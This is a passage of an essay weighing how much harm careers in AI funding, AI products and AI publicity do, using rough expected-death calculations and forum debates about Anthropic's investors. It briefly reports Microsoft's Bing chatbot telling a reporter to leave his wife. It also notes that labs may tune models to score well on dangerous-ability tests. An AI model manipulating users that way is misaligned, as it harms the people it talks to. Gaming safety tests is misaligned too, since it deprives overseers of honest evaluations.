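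A year of capabilities work caused 960 expected deaths after accounting for replaceability, so the engineer would do almost nine times as much harm at the lab as the whole $10 million does. The assumption about speed may overstate the harm done by the money. Christiano thought that increasing spending by 2–5% for one year would speed up AI by less than a week, which implies a speed-up of at most 0.4–1% for each 1% of extra spending.

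The $725 billion is a rough estimate of spending on better AI. It includes data centres that the four companies build for ordinary cloud customers and for running finished models, so a large part of it doesn't pay for better AI. It also leaves out researchers' salaries and all spending by other companies, including Chinese ones. If the true total were only a quarter of $725 billion, the investment would cause about 440 expected deaths instead of 110.

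Habryka's multiplier gives a similar result. If money for a lab does four times as much as the average dollar in AI, the $10 million again causes about 440 deaths. But the multiplier and the smaller total both correct for the fact that most AI spending doesn't go towards AGI, so applying both in full would make that correction twice.

Christiano's guess about his own career also suggests that a researcher can matter more than a great deal of money. His wild guess was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If $10 billion brought it forward by one to two weeks in 2023, three days would have taken about $2–4 billion. But few people worked on language models in those years, and a new employee in 2026 should not expect to have nearly as large an effect.

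### When funding does more harm than research

The comparison changes if the money is harder to replace. The next table uses a multiplier of 4 for money that goes to labs and 0.4 for money that goes to applications. The shares are invented.

| Use of $10 million | Share nobody else would have supplied | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A place in an oversubscribed round at a lab | 1% | 44 |
| Seed money for an application company | 50% | 220 |
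| A large round at a lab | 10% | 440 |
| The first cheque to a new lab | 50% | 2,200 |

With these figures, giving a lab $10 million does more harm than the engineer's year of research if more than 22% of the money would not have come from anyone else. Without the multiplier, that threshold rises to 87%. The harm also depends on the amount invested. An investor who puts in $100 million, 90% of which others would have supplied, causes 4,400 expected deaths.

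This calculation probably understates the harm of the first cheque to a new lab, because it counts only what that money buys, and the lab may go on to raise billions more and force its rivals to move faster. The commenter's guess about how much Anthropic had shortened timelines implied 20–33 million expected deaths. Suppose a new lab would have the same effect if it succeeded. An investor's first cheque would then do more harm than a year of capabilities work if it had more than about a one in 20,000 to 35,000 chance of creating a successful lab that would not otherwise have existed.

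That guess may be too high, especially for a lab that starts now. If a successful new lab had only a tenth of the effect, a chance of one in 2,000 to 3,500 would still be enough for the cheque to do more harm than the year of research. An investor who backs a serious team of unknown researchers could easily exceed that chance.

So funding AI is among the most harmful jobs for people who give new labs their start or control sums so large that few others could replace them, but not for someone who buys public shares or takes a small place in a popular round. An associate falls in between, because she can find an unknown team but can't decide to invest in it. If the fund recruiting the engineer mostly backs applications, its offer looks less harmful than the lab's. If the fund is looking for the next AI lab, and wants her because she knows which researchers are about to leave the current ones,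 its offer may well be the worst of the three.

### Investing in order to give

Some people who fear AI invest in it and plan to spend the profits on safety. Jaan Tallinn is the best-known example. He made a fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009 and put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. In 2021 he also led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, according to the EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry.

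Tallinn at first hoped to influence the companies. He told Semafor that he had wanted "to displace money that doesn't care", but that this plan had failed. He complained that people worried about the danger in private but avoided any steps in public that would address it.

In a forum discussion, he gave a different defence of his investments, arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that without him Anthropic would most likely have got its money from ordinary venture funds. He can also give more to AI safety when his investments do well. If AI progresses quickly, his shares rise in value when the world most needs the donations.

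The argument looks strong numerically if other investors would have replaced most of the money. Suppose that $10 million invested in a large round at a lab grows to $30 million, while the same sum invested outside AI would have grown to $20 million, and the investor gives the $10 million difference to safety research. At an invented cost of $300,000 per researcher per year, the gift pays for about 33 years of work. Using the earlier figure of 1,600 expected lives saved per year by an additional safety researcher, it saves about 53,000 lives, against 440 deaths from the investment. Even if safety research achieved only a hundredth of that, the investor would come out slightly ahead.

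She still has to give the money away in time, though, and shareholders in private companies often can't sell when they want to. Tallinn called this illiquidity a big constraint on his giving, and conceded that investing in start-ups to give "does not work too well" if timelines are very short. This weakens his argument about fast progress, because his shares may be worth most when he has the least time left to sell them.

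A fund associate who plans to donate has the same difficulty. She can give part of her salary from the first month, but any share of the fund's profits usually arrives years later. If she expects transformative AI by 2029, she should probably count only her salary when she estimates how much she can give.

### Did safety-minded investors speed up the race?

Tallinn's critics think the early money helped Anthropic more than he admits. One argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without him and Moskovitz, and would have preferred people worried about AI to agree not to help start another lab, even if that meant giving up influence over Anthropic and any profits. Tallinn answered that the founders would have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. He thinks they chose investors like him because they did not want a venture fund's need for profit to shape their early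 strategy.

If the early investors did cause Anthropic to exist, their profits could hardly make up for the harm that the commenter's guess implies. Saving 20–33 million expected lives at 1,600 per researcher per year would take 12,500 to 21,000 researcher-years, or six to ten years of work by a hypothetical field of 2,000 safety researchers. But the calculation should also include Anthropic's safety research and its effect on other labs' policies. Critics who think these have done little good would still have to consider whether somebody else would have funded Anthropic.

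Tallinn is probably right that somebody else would have invested in Anthropic. In 2021 its founders were already well-known researchers from OpenAI, and their investors included Schmidt. Google's $300 million is weaker evidence, because it came after ChatGPT had made such companies fashionable. After the first round, Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to effective altruism, bought $500 million of non-voting shares through his company FTX. That was four times the size of the first round, and it may have been harder to replace because so few investors were offering such sums to AI labs.

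The investors' approval may have been harder to replace than their money. Another critic argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it, so more such investors would have meant more recruits. Tallinn thought his involvement might have helped with early recruiting, but he wasn't sure. By the earlier figures, attracting even a few capabilities researchers could do more harm than investing $10 million that others would have supplied anyway.

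Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. By the time he wrote about the decision, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted its leaders to be careful enough. He also noted that a separate company would hold the shares for investors like him, and its manager would cast the votes. Without a vote, he could not have used his investment to make Anthropic more careful.

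Someone replied that Dai could have invested in Anthropic and then criticised it in public, since his share of the money would have been trivial. The critic who had raised the point about staff doubted this would work. Companies tend to leave investors who criticise them out of later rounds, and an investor loses money if she successfully lobbies for a law that slows the company down. Dai also feared that owning shares would bias his judgement. The engineer would face similar pressure at the fund, where the partners could hardly keep an associate who warned the public against companies they had invested in.

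Tallinn accepted part of this criticism. He said the worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky before investing. He still did not think it was obvious that the world would have been better if he had refused. He also granted that critics might fairly judge his investments as a policy rather than one at a time. If everyone who fears AI reasons that others will fund it anyway, together they may supply money and approval it would not otherwise have had. Dai doubted that we can infer much about other people's decisions from one person's, and preferred to rely on ordinary moral intuitions.

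The first critic proposed that investors who fear a company will do harm publish their concerns before investing, so that engineers considering a job there can read them. Tallinn replied that he could hardly remember worrying that a start-up outside AI would do more harm than good. If the engineer joins the fund, she could ask the partners whether they would let her publish such concerns, and she would learn a good deal from their answer about how much influence to expect.

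## Building AI products and tools

The engineer's third offer comes from the start-up that makes an app for accountants. The start-up doesn't train large models, so its app could make AI more dangerous only through how other people respond to it.

In a March 2023 forum discussion, someone asked whether it is ethical for a person who expects an AI catastrophe to found a company that builds products on existing AI models, such as an app that counts calories from photographs of meals. Firms once had to train models to do something new before anyone would call them AI companies, but by 2023 many just sent plain-English instructions to a model that somebody else had trained. The questioner called firms that advance the state of the art "capabilities companies" and firms that merely use it "product companies". One reader welcomed the distinction and thought that product companies don't meaningfully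 increase the risk of extinction. The questioner was less sure, because more customers should lead to better models in the long run, and listed arguments on both sides with an answer to each.

### How an app could speed up AI

A product company pays for the models it uses, and the lab that sells them can spend that money on training new models. The questioner replied that models might become a commodity like wheat, which many sellers offer at much the same quality. Competition would then push prices down until no lab earned more than an ordinary return for its investors. Apps could also run on free models that anyone can download.

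The app may also push rival founders to buy OpenAI's best model, even if its own founder pays OpenAI nothing. Almost anyone can start a company like this, so the calorie counter will soon have competitors, and one way to beat them is to use a stronger model. The questioner answered that a company without competitors might invest just as much, as America's telephone monopoly did at Bell Labs. That comparison doesn't suit a small app, because Bell Labs did basic research, while the owner of the only calorie counter could save money by keeping last year's model.

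The third worry was that your product could displace other founders into AI capabilities work. If you build the calorie counter, the person who would have built it makes an AI fitness coach instead. Whoever had planned the fitness coach turns to software that does the work of middle managers, and the founder who had planned that gives up and becomes a senior scientist at OpenAI. The questioner doubted that people change their plans so quickly, and thought the other founder would more likely build a calorie counter anyway, lose to yours within six months and go back to ordinary programming. But the questioner conceded that people who lose their first choice go into capabilities work more often than into alignment, especially while capabilities work pays more.

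Displacement can also work in the other direction, because a start-up hires programmers, including the engineer, who might otherwise have joined a lab. She would be joining a company that already exists, so she would displace only the runner-up for her post, who would probably find a similar job at another app company.

### Did models become a commodity?

Anthropic's sales suggest that they did not. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that by 31 October its run rate, or what it would earn in a year at its current pace, was about $81 billion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate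 near $50 billion.

In a commodity market, prices fall towards the cost of serving customers, but Anthropic's prices moved further above that cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

The forecast was more accurate about profit. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, far less than its operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025.

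But the engineer can't judge how much a lab speeds up AI by its profit, because a lab that spends every spare dollar on its next model speeds up AI as much as it can and makes no profit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and its own use of Claude. That $5.93 billion equals about 36 cents for every dollar its customers paid.

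The free models did arrive. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, and says that downloadable models from Meta and DeepSeek have narrowed the gap. It argues that large customers stay anyway, because they have built Claude into their systems and rely on Anthropic's support. The note is investment research, so its estimates are partly judgement, but they fit the revenue figures. The commodity argument is therefore wrong about the industry as a whole, though it can still hold for one company. For example, if a free model reads invoices well enough, the accountants' start-up can run it on rented computers without paying a lab.

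### A start-up that pays a lab $2 million a year

Suppose instead that the start-up pays Anthropic $2 million a year, which is 0.0025% of Anthropic's $81 billion revenue run rate. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that this figure followed a one-month surge and that Anthropic warned of slower growth. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.8 billion a quarter, the share would be 0.003%.

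To turn this share into time, we need several more assumptions. Without the start-up, many of its customers would buy a rival app that also pays a lab, so suppose that only 25% of the money is new. Suppose also that 1% more revenue makes Anthropic 1% faster, and that Anthropic supplies a quarter of the world's progress in AI. These numbers are invented. As before, a lost year adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

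| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lab's revenue | $2 million ÷ $81 billion | 0.0025% |
| Share nobody else would have paid | 25% of 0.0025% | 0.0006% |
| Increase in the lab's speed | 1 × 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| Increase in the speed of all progress | 25% of 0.0006% | 0.00015% |
| Time brought forward by a year of payments | 0.00015% of a year | About 50 seconds |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 0.0000015 years × 1 percentage point per year × 8 billion | About 120 |

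The calculation used for the venture fund gives a similar estimate. If $500,000 of the $2 million is new and, as Tom's Hardware estimates, the lab keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it has $330,000 more to spend. In that calculation, an extra $1 million for a lab caused about 440 expected deaths, assuming each dollar counted for four times as much as the average AI dollar. At that rate, $330,000 causes about 145.

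Both results may be much too high in the short run, because Anthropic has plenty of cash. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion. But it lacked computing power, and told investors that its customers consistently wanted more than it could supply, so if the accountants' start-up left, another customer would probably use the capacity within days.

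Revenue matters more over several years. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware puts its orders at roughly $800 billion. The five contracts with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice what the company was earning in the second quarter. Anthropic can keep making such commitments only if it and its investors expect customers to pay for them, and each steady customer supports that expectation a little. This effect carries less weight for someone who expects transformative AI by 2029, since chips a lab orders in 2027 may come too late to matter.

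The engineer is also only one employee. If the start-up would sell 5% less without her, her year there causes about 6 expected deaths, compared with 960 for the year of capabilities work. A different guess about the risk added by a lost year would change both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio would stay the same. For the two jobs to be equally harmful, the other assumptions would together have to be wrong by a factor of about 160.

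Displacement could matter more than the payments. If her decision had a 1% chance of sending somebody else into a year of capabilities work, that alone would add almost 10 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of keeping somebody out would prevent almost as many.

### When the customer is a large coding tool

The founder of a product company is responsible for more of its payments than an employee is. Under the same assumptions, a founder whose company pays a lab $16 million a year does as much harm as the engineer would in a year of capabilities work. Few companies pay that much. Financial Express reports that about 250 customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 each paid at least $1 million.

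Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They paid an average of about $1.7 billion each, more than a thousand times what the accountants' start-up would have paid in the same period. On these figures, an employee who increased such a customer's purchases by 1% would do more harm than the year of capabilities work. The estimate is less reliable for customers this large, because if a popular coding tool disappeared, many of its users would switch to the lab's own tool and the lab would lose little revenue.

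Unlike a calorie counter, a better coding tool can also directly speed up the work of engineers at AI labs and chip companies, who write code all day. Coding tools also put more pressure on rivals to improve their models, because programmers always have harder programs to write and can use almost any improvement. An accountant wants an app to read invoices correctly, and once a model does that, a stronger one adds little. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), much of the growth in Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

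### Influence, donations and useful products

The questioner first defended product companies as a way to gain influence, arguing that people who worry about AI should hold some power in the industry, or at least be customers whom the labs want to please. The questioner cited Oskar Schindler, who used his position as an arms manufacturer in Nazi Germany to save more than 1,000 Jews. But the questioner then objected that power and money are addictive. People who cared deeply about safety founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the questioner was not impressed by the result.

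A small customer has little influence over an AI lab. If a company that supplies 0.0025% of Anthropic's revenue threatened to leave, it would hardly matter to Anthropic. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% in 2025. Anthropic might have listened if either had asked for stricter safety testing. By 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%. The influence argument therefore applies only to a few very large companies, and only if their managers would risk losing access to a model they depend on.

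The second defence was that a founder who gets rich can pay for safety work. The questioner objected that the world might end before the founder had the money. Jaan Tallinn had the same problem with shares he could not sell. This problem matters less for an employee who gives from her salary. At the invented rates used earlier, $300,000 and 1,600 expected lives saved per researcher per year, the engineer could offset 6 expected deaths by giving about $1,100 a year. If safety research achieved only a hundredth of that, she would need to give about $110,000 a year, which is more than most salaries.

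Finally, a good product makes people healthier or more productive, and some of those people do safety research. The questioner asked whether a founder would sell only to safety groups, and whether investors would allow it. This hardly matters for the accountants' app, because neither labs nor safety groups need it much. It matters for a coding tool, since labs have far more staff and computing power than safety groups and would gain more from the same improvement. A founder could give safety groups the tool for free at little cost, but would lose much more money by refusing to sell to labs.

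### Jobs between products and capabilities

Many jobs fit neither of the questioner's categories. Chip designers and people who write general software for training models don't sell AI products, yet the 2022 ranking put them third. The revenue figures support ranking chip work highly. In 2026 Anthropic had plenty of cash but too little computing power, so an engineer who made AI chips faster or easier to produce would relieve a shortage that another $2 million could not. One expert 80,000 Hours surveyed adds that an improvement matters less if it suits only today's hardware or models, or if others are doing nearly the same work.

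Training software can affect even more money per person. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion in six months on computing for training, research and internal use, or about $12 billion a year. An engineer who made that computing 0.1% more efficient would save Anthropic about $12 million a year, six times what the start-up pays it. Other labs that used the same software would save money too. Few people achieve this in a year, but one good change to a widely used program can be enough.

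Data jobs with the same title may serve very different purposes. One person might label photographs of faulty machine parts to help a factory, while another writes hard programming problems with automatic checks that a lab uses for reinforcement learning. An applicant can ask which customers buy the data and whether they use it to train general models.

The same question helps with evaluation tools. A program that tests whether an app reads invoices correctly has little effect on anything else. But a lab can adjust its model until it scores higher on a test of general ability, and *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that the same can happen with tests for dangerous abilities. An outside group can reduce that risk by keeping its questions secret and testing the model only after training.

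Agent software is the closest of these to the frontier. It surrounds a model with a program that splits a task into steps, lets the model use other software and checks the results. In a later forum discussion about jobs in AI applications, one participant thought that hardly any of them add to the knowledge needed to automate people entirely, except work on frontier models and perhaps on state-of-the-art agent software. General agent software can process invoices, but it can also run experiments, so improving it may speed up AI research. If the engineer's job at the start-up were to build agents for any office task, and the company published the code, she should use an estimate higher than 6 expected deaths.

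Product work inside a lab is much like work on the accountants' app from day to day, but the lab keeps all of the revenue. Zvi quotes Anthropic as telling investors that each employee supports over $6.6 million of yearly revenue, more than three times the start-up's whole bill. One more designer adds less than this average, but a designer who raised Anthropic's revenue by 0.01% would still bring in about $8 million a year. The lab also learns from its own product where the model fails and which answers users reject, and can use some of this information in training. An outside app gives the lab much less, particularly if its contract forbids training on customers' data.

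People who join a lab to work on products may also find it hard to do only that. In another forum discussion, one participant argued that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have too much freedom and initiative to claim that they work only on products and don't further the company's central mission. According to Zvi, the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. The forum participant suggested avoiding the specialist labs and the AI divisions of large technology companies. An engineer who worked elsewhere could plausibly say that she cares about helping businesses and not about building superintelligence. This rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't exclude jobs at chip makers or data suppliers, which may do more harm than some of the jobs it forbids.

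### A lower-risk place to learn

80,000 Hours lists working at companies that build AI products as an alternative to working at a lab, provided the companies do not bring transformative AI closer. It thinks people can learn machine learning there, and that some of these companies do good directly, for example in medicine or by helping people make decisions. The reader who welcomed the distinction between product and capabilities companies agreed, and thought that working on products was a fine way to prepare for alignment research but that doing capabilities work was a bad one.

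Whether this is good advice for the engineer depends on what she wants to learn. At the accountants' start-up she would learn how models fail when customers rely on them, and how to test them and limit what they can do. Those skills would help her test models for dangerous abilities or build safeguards. She would learn little about training large models, which the start-up doesn't do. An academic group or a non-profit such as Redwood Research would teach her more about alignment research that involves training. The charity also points out that people can learn many of the relevant skills in jobs outside AI, such as software engineering at a large technology firm.

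### Replacing other people's work

Some objections to AI products have nothing to do with catastrophe. A job seeker started the discussion about jobs in AI applications after noticing that most of the advertised positions aimed to automate other people's work. They thought an automated doctor could do a lot of good if built well but might do more harm than good if rushed, and that automating creative work was a mistake.

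One reply distinguished between automating tasks, jobs and people. Automating a task removes some drudgery and leaves the rest of the job, but it can still lead to job losses. In the reply's example, each member of a team of ten produces 25% more. If the employer can use the extra output, all ten stay; if not, eight are enough. Automating whole jobs frees people for other work but disrupts lives, and some people cannot adapt. Automating people means leaving them unable to do anything an employer would pay for. According to the reply, this is wrong unless society first makes sure that they have enough to live on and a valued place, and probably no current product could do it.

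The accountants' app mostly automates tasks. Suppose 500 firms with ten bookkeepers each buy it, and a fifth of them need no extra output. Those 100 firms could then manage with 200 fewer bookkeepers in total. The engineer should not add this number to her 6 expected deaths, because those deaths disappear if the sceptics are right about AI. The bookkeepers would lose their jobs whether or not the sceptics are right, just as they would to ordinary accounting software. A rival app might also have replaced many of them, so her own effect is smaller than 200.

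Another participant in the discussion thought that such worries hardly matter because most AI start-ups disappear within a few years, and advised the job seeker to look for pleasant colleagues and a chance to build something that works. The job seeker replied that one start-up in a hundred might become big, and nobody knows in advance which one. That is a good reason to consider what a product would do if it succeeded. By that standard, an app that lets a small firm take on more clients looks better than one sold mainly as a way to dismiss staff.

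## How much harm hype and publicity do

All three of the engineer's offers could include some publicity. The lab might send her to conferences to present its results, the fund might want her to praise the companies it has backed, and the start-up might ask her to demonstrate its app. Publicity is the whole job for people who work in marketing, communications or developer relations (teaching outside programmers to build on a company's models), report on AI for newspapers, or write presentations to persuade investors. One of the experts 80,000 Hours surveyed thought that creating excitement about a lab's results was probably worse than a junior technical job there.

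In this debate, hype means publicity that raises attention to AI and expectations of it, whether or not the claims are true. Many academics use the word more narrowly. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about a system without support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. Such claims do their own harm, for instance when a hospital buys a tool that doesn't work. But accurate publicity may speed up AI more, because rivals get better models by copying a method that works and lose months if they copy a useless one. False claims can still make rivals hurry. Thais mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition test to advertise its score. A competitor who believed the score would have tried to beat it.

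### Hype and quiet publication

Soares wants people who do capabilities work to keep their results to themselves. In a forum discussion of that advice, one commenter agreed that publishing the work is worse than only doing it, and added that hyping it is worse still. The commenter argued that hype draws other organisations' attention, points them towards the most effective kind of capabilities work, and makes it politically easier to win support for a project. As an example, the commenter gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The commenter expected that the intense media coverage of GPT-3 had made it much easier for researchers at Google Brain to get the money and backing to train PaLM, a very large language model that Google announced in 2022.

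This was a guess, but a plausible one. A research team in a large company competes with other teams for computing power. The managers who allocate it don't read most research papers, but they do read newspapers, and shareholders ask them why a smaller company is ahead. They might therefore give a team a bigger budget because of a headline when a paper would not have persuaded them.

The doubter would not have been surprised if the story about PaLM were true. Both commenters thought it might already be too late for publicity about language models to make a difference, because the large labs knew about them. The doubter worried more about a new insight into which path leads to AGI, like the scaling hypothesis in 2018, the idea that models keep improving as developers make them larger and train them on more data. If almost everyone adopted such an insight, AGI would come significantly sooner.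 But a paper that got little publicity might do just as much harm, because OpenAI and DeepMind, the labs deliberately trying to build AGI, would read it.

The two commenters could agree about PaLM and still disagree about hype if they feared progress by different groups. Headlines add little to the harm of publishing if transformative AI will come from two or three labs that read every paper. They matter much more if the danger grows with the number of competitors, because they reach companies and governments that would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Habryka worried about ChatGPT partly for this reason.

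### Gopher and Chinchilla

The critic of hype cited DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a large language model, as one that came out without much fanfare. The doubter replied that there had been little to make a fuss about. The paper used no groundbreaking techniques, and it showed that DeepMind had started building large language models, which people already expected after a well-known researcher moved there from OpenAI. DeepMind's next language model, Chinchilla, attracted a lot of attention.

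DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed other labs how to get more from the computers they already had. Researchers had previously advised labs to spend almost all extra computing power on larger models and to increase the training text only slowly. DeepMind found this wasteful. It trained a smaller model on more text, using about as much computing power as its earlier model Gopher had needed, and got better results.

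Although the two models came from the same lab, comparing them can't show how much damage the attention did beyond the damage done by Chinchilla's paper itself. That paper was also far more useful to rivals, and it probably attracted attention for that reason. The comparison does support the doubter's suspicion that important capabilities work never stays quiet for long in such a closely watched field. If that's right, a publicist who promotes such work changes less than she seems to.

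A similar argument followed in the summer of 2022, after the blogger nostalgebraist wrote a popular explanation of the Chinchilla paper on LessWrong. A reader thought that the major labs had already worked out the result, but that younger ones might have needed a couple of months of staff time to do so, and guessed that the post had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. nostalgebraist asked what had happened because of the post that would not have happened anyway. The paper had been public for four months. A forum for people interested in large models had linked to it the day it came out, and a detailed explanation had appeared on LessWrong three days later, so a lab running experiments of this kind could hardly have missed it.

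The reader's estimate that the post brought AI forward by one to four weeks is too high, even on generous assumptions. If the post saved two full months for every lab that learned from it, those labs would have to supply between an eighth and almost half of the world's AI progress to have that effect, yet the reader believed that the major labs had learned nothing from it. Christiano guessed the same one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT, and a blog post about a four-month-old paper can't plausibly have done as much.

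In *hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, Soares, writing as So8res, praised DeepMind for apparently avoiding hype, though he would rather it had not published Chinchilla at all. He thought the company had led the excitement about AGI from about 2013 to 2016 and then stepped back. AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, got much less promotion than it could have had. He conceded that DeepMind's results may have been harder to promote because it worked less on language models, but he thought it had probably made some deliberate effort to avoid hype and had hurt its own position in the race by doing so. If he is right, companies can choose how much they promote their work, and a communications director who argues for less promotion could reduce the harm.

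### What rivals did after GPT-3

Before the boom, some observers did not expect GPT-3 to change much. In *scaling hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research, much less "kick off an 'arms race'". According to another comment from the time, Google Brain was too practical for such expensive speculation, and DeepMind expected to build AGI by imitating the brain one part at a time. Yet by the time Gwern wrote *scaling hypothesis revisited*, about a year and a half after an earlier note, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3. DeepMind and Google Brain were both prioritising scale, with models including Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

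Rivals did follow OpenAI, but their researchers could have learned everything they needed from the GPT-3 paper, so the publicity mattered only if it persuaded their managers sooner than the researchers could have alone. If it saved Google six months, and Google then supplied a fifth of all progress, transformative AI would arrive about five weeks earlier. If it saved Google two weeks, transformative AI would arrive less than three days earlier. These numbers are invented, but either result would be an enormous effect for a few months of news coverage. Publicity can do a lot of harm when powerful people have not yet noticed something true and important.

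### How ChatGPT became a sensation

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines recurring metaphors, stories and theatrical effects in the much larger wave of attention that followed ChatGPT. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Mistral, including archived versions that show how their wording changed. The study also covers what 17 prominent people, such as Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote or said about chatbots, and 86 *New York Times* articles selected from several hundred search results for November 2022 to August 2024.

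Four themes came up repeatedly. First, companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the early ChatGPT could not look anything up and often invented facts. Its opening page carried the words "Ask me anything", and Meta later used nearly the same phrase. Second, eerie behaviour fascinated journalists and users, especially when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Third, newspapers described the companies as fighting a battle. Fourth, famous people predicted either a wonderful future or the end of humanity. Bareis argues that these themes reinforced one another, and that the companies, the press and an enthralled public all helped to spread them.

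The study is good evidence that much of the excitement came from people who didn't work in marketing. The *New York Times* used the language of battle more than the chief executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. A journalist who writes about an arms race may therefore add to race dynamics even when no publicist is involved.

The study can't show how much the excitement sped up AI, and Bareis lists the lack of investment data as a limitation. The study also chose ChatGPT because it had become a sensation. To learn how much the four themes contributed to the excitement, one would have to compare ChatGPT with products whose makers used the same language but attracted little interest.

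### Separating publicity from the product and the money

Bareis makes one such comparison in passing, between ChatGPT and BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had released three months earlier, in August 2022. BlenderBot gave wrong answers, Meta took it down, and the public soon forgot it. Bareis points out that ChatGPT also made things up, and attributes much of its success to how OpenAI presented it and to the playful chat format. But Meta was one of the best-known companies in the world and OpenAI was not, so Meta should have won if publicity had been decisive. ChatGPT had about 100 million users by February 2023, most likely because people tried it, found it useful or amusing, and told their friends. Word of mouth is publicity too, but it follows from the quality of the product, so the engineers who built the product deserve more of the blame for it than the press office.

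Rivals also had a commercial reason to react. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google, told the *New York Times* that the company had to compete to stop Bing from replacing Google search. On his account, Google reacted because Microsoft threatened its main source of income. It would have faced the same threat if users had switched to Bing without any press coverage.

Investors had also been putting large and growing sums into AI for years before ChatGPT, when most of the public had never used a chatbot. Thais cites an estimate that private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and ChatGPT came out only in the last month of that period. Earlier hype may explain some of the growth. Thais describes a loop in which investors expect quick results, researchers exaggerate how fast and original their work is to get funding, and media coverage shapes what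 everyone believes is possible.

The critic of hype counted visibly making a lot of money as a kind of publicity. For someone choosing a job, it is better to consider revenue and publicity separately, since a salesperson affects revenue and a press officer mainly affects attention. The distinction matters more in 2026 than it did in 2022, because an investor who wants to know whether AI makes money can read Anthropic's prospectus and will probably trust its revenue figures more than any advertisement.

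### What one more publicist adds in 2026

ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so hardly any investor, executive or minister still needs to hear that AI works. One more person saying so should have much less effect now than in 2020 or 2022.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how small the effect could be. Suppose that all the publicity about AI in a year brings transformative AI forward by one week more than the products and their revenue would have alone, and that 50,000 people worldwide do comparable publicity work. As with researchers, assume that an extra person adds 40% as much as the average one, and that 30% of her work would not get done without her. Assume again that each lost year adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

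| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of one publicist | 1 week ÷ 50,000 | About 12 seconds |
| Effect of one more publicist | 40% of 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Share nobody else would have supplied | 30% of 5 seconds | About 1.5 seconds |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 1.5 seconds × 1 percentage point per year × 8 billion | About 4 |

The year of capabilities work caused 960. The publicist would cause only about 60, even if a year of publicity brought AI forward by 16 weeks, the high end of Habryka's guess for ChatGPT's effect.

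The harm varies widely around that average. Thousands of press officers write announcements that almost nobody reads, while a few people can change what governments and large investors believe. Someone responsible for one five-hundredth of that week would do as much harm as the capabilities engineer. A chief executive who gives interviews all over the world could easily reach that level, and so might the person who plans a major launch or writes the presentation for a multibillion-dollar funding round. The surveyed expert thought exciting people about a lab was worse than doing a junior technical job, which is plausible for these roles but much less so for editing the lab's newsletter.

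Most people in marketing do more harm through the revenue they bring in than through the attention they attract. In the earlier example, $500,000 of new revenue for a lab caused about 120 expected deaths. At that rate, less than $20,000 of new revenue does as much harm as the publicist's effect on attention, and $4 million a year does as much as the capabilities job. A good marketing manager or developer relations specialist could bring in $4 million, which is 0.005% of Anthropic's run rate, though Anthropic's shortage of computing power would reduce their effect in the short run.

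Researchers who advertise their own results can teach rivals something new, however famous AI has become, for instance by explaining in a talk why a new training method works. The doubter was therefore right to worry about new insights. If the engineer joins the lab, one clear conference talk about how it trained its model could do more harm than a year of ordinary press work.

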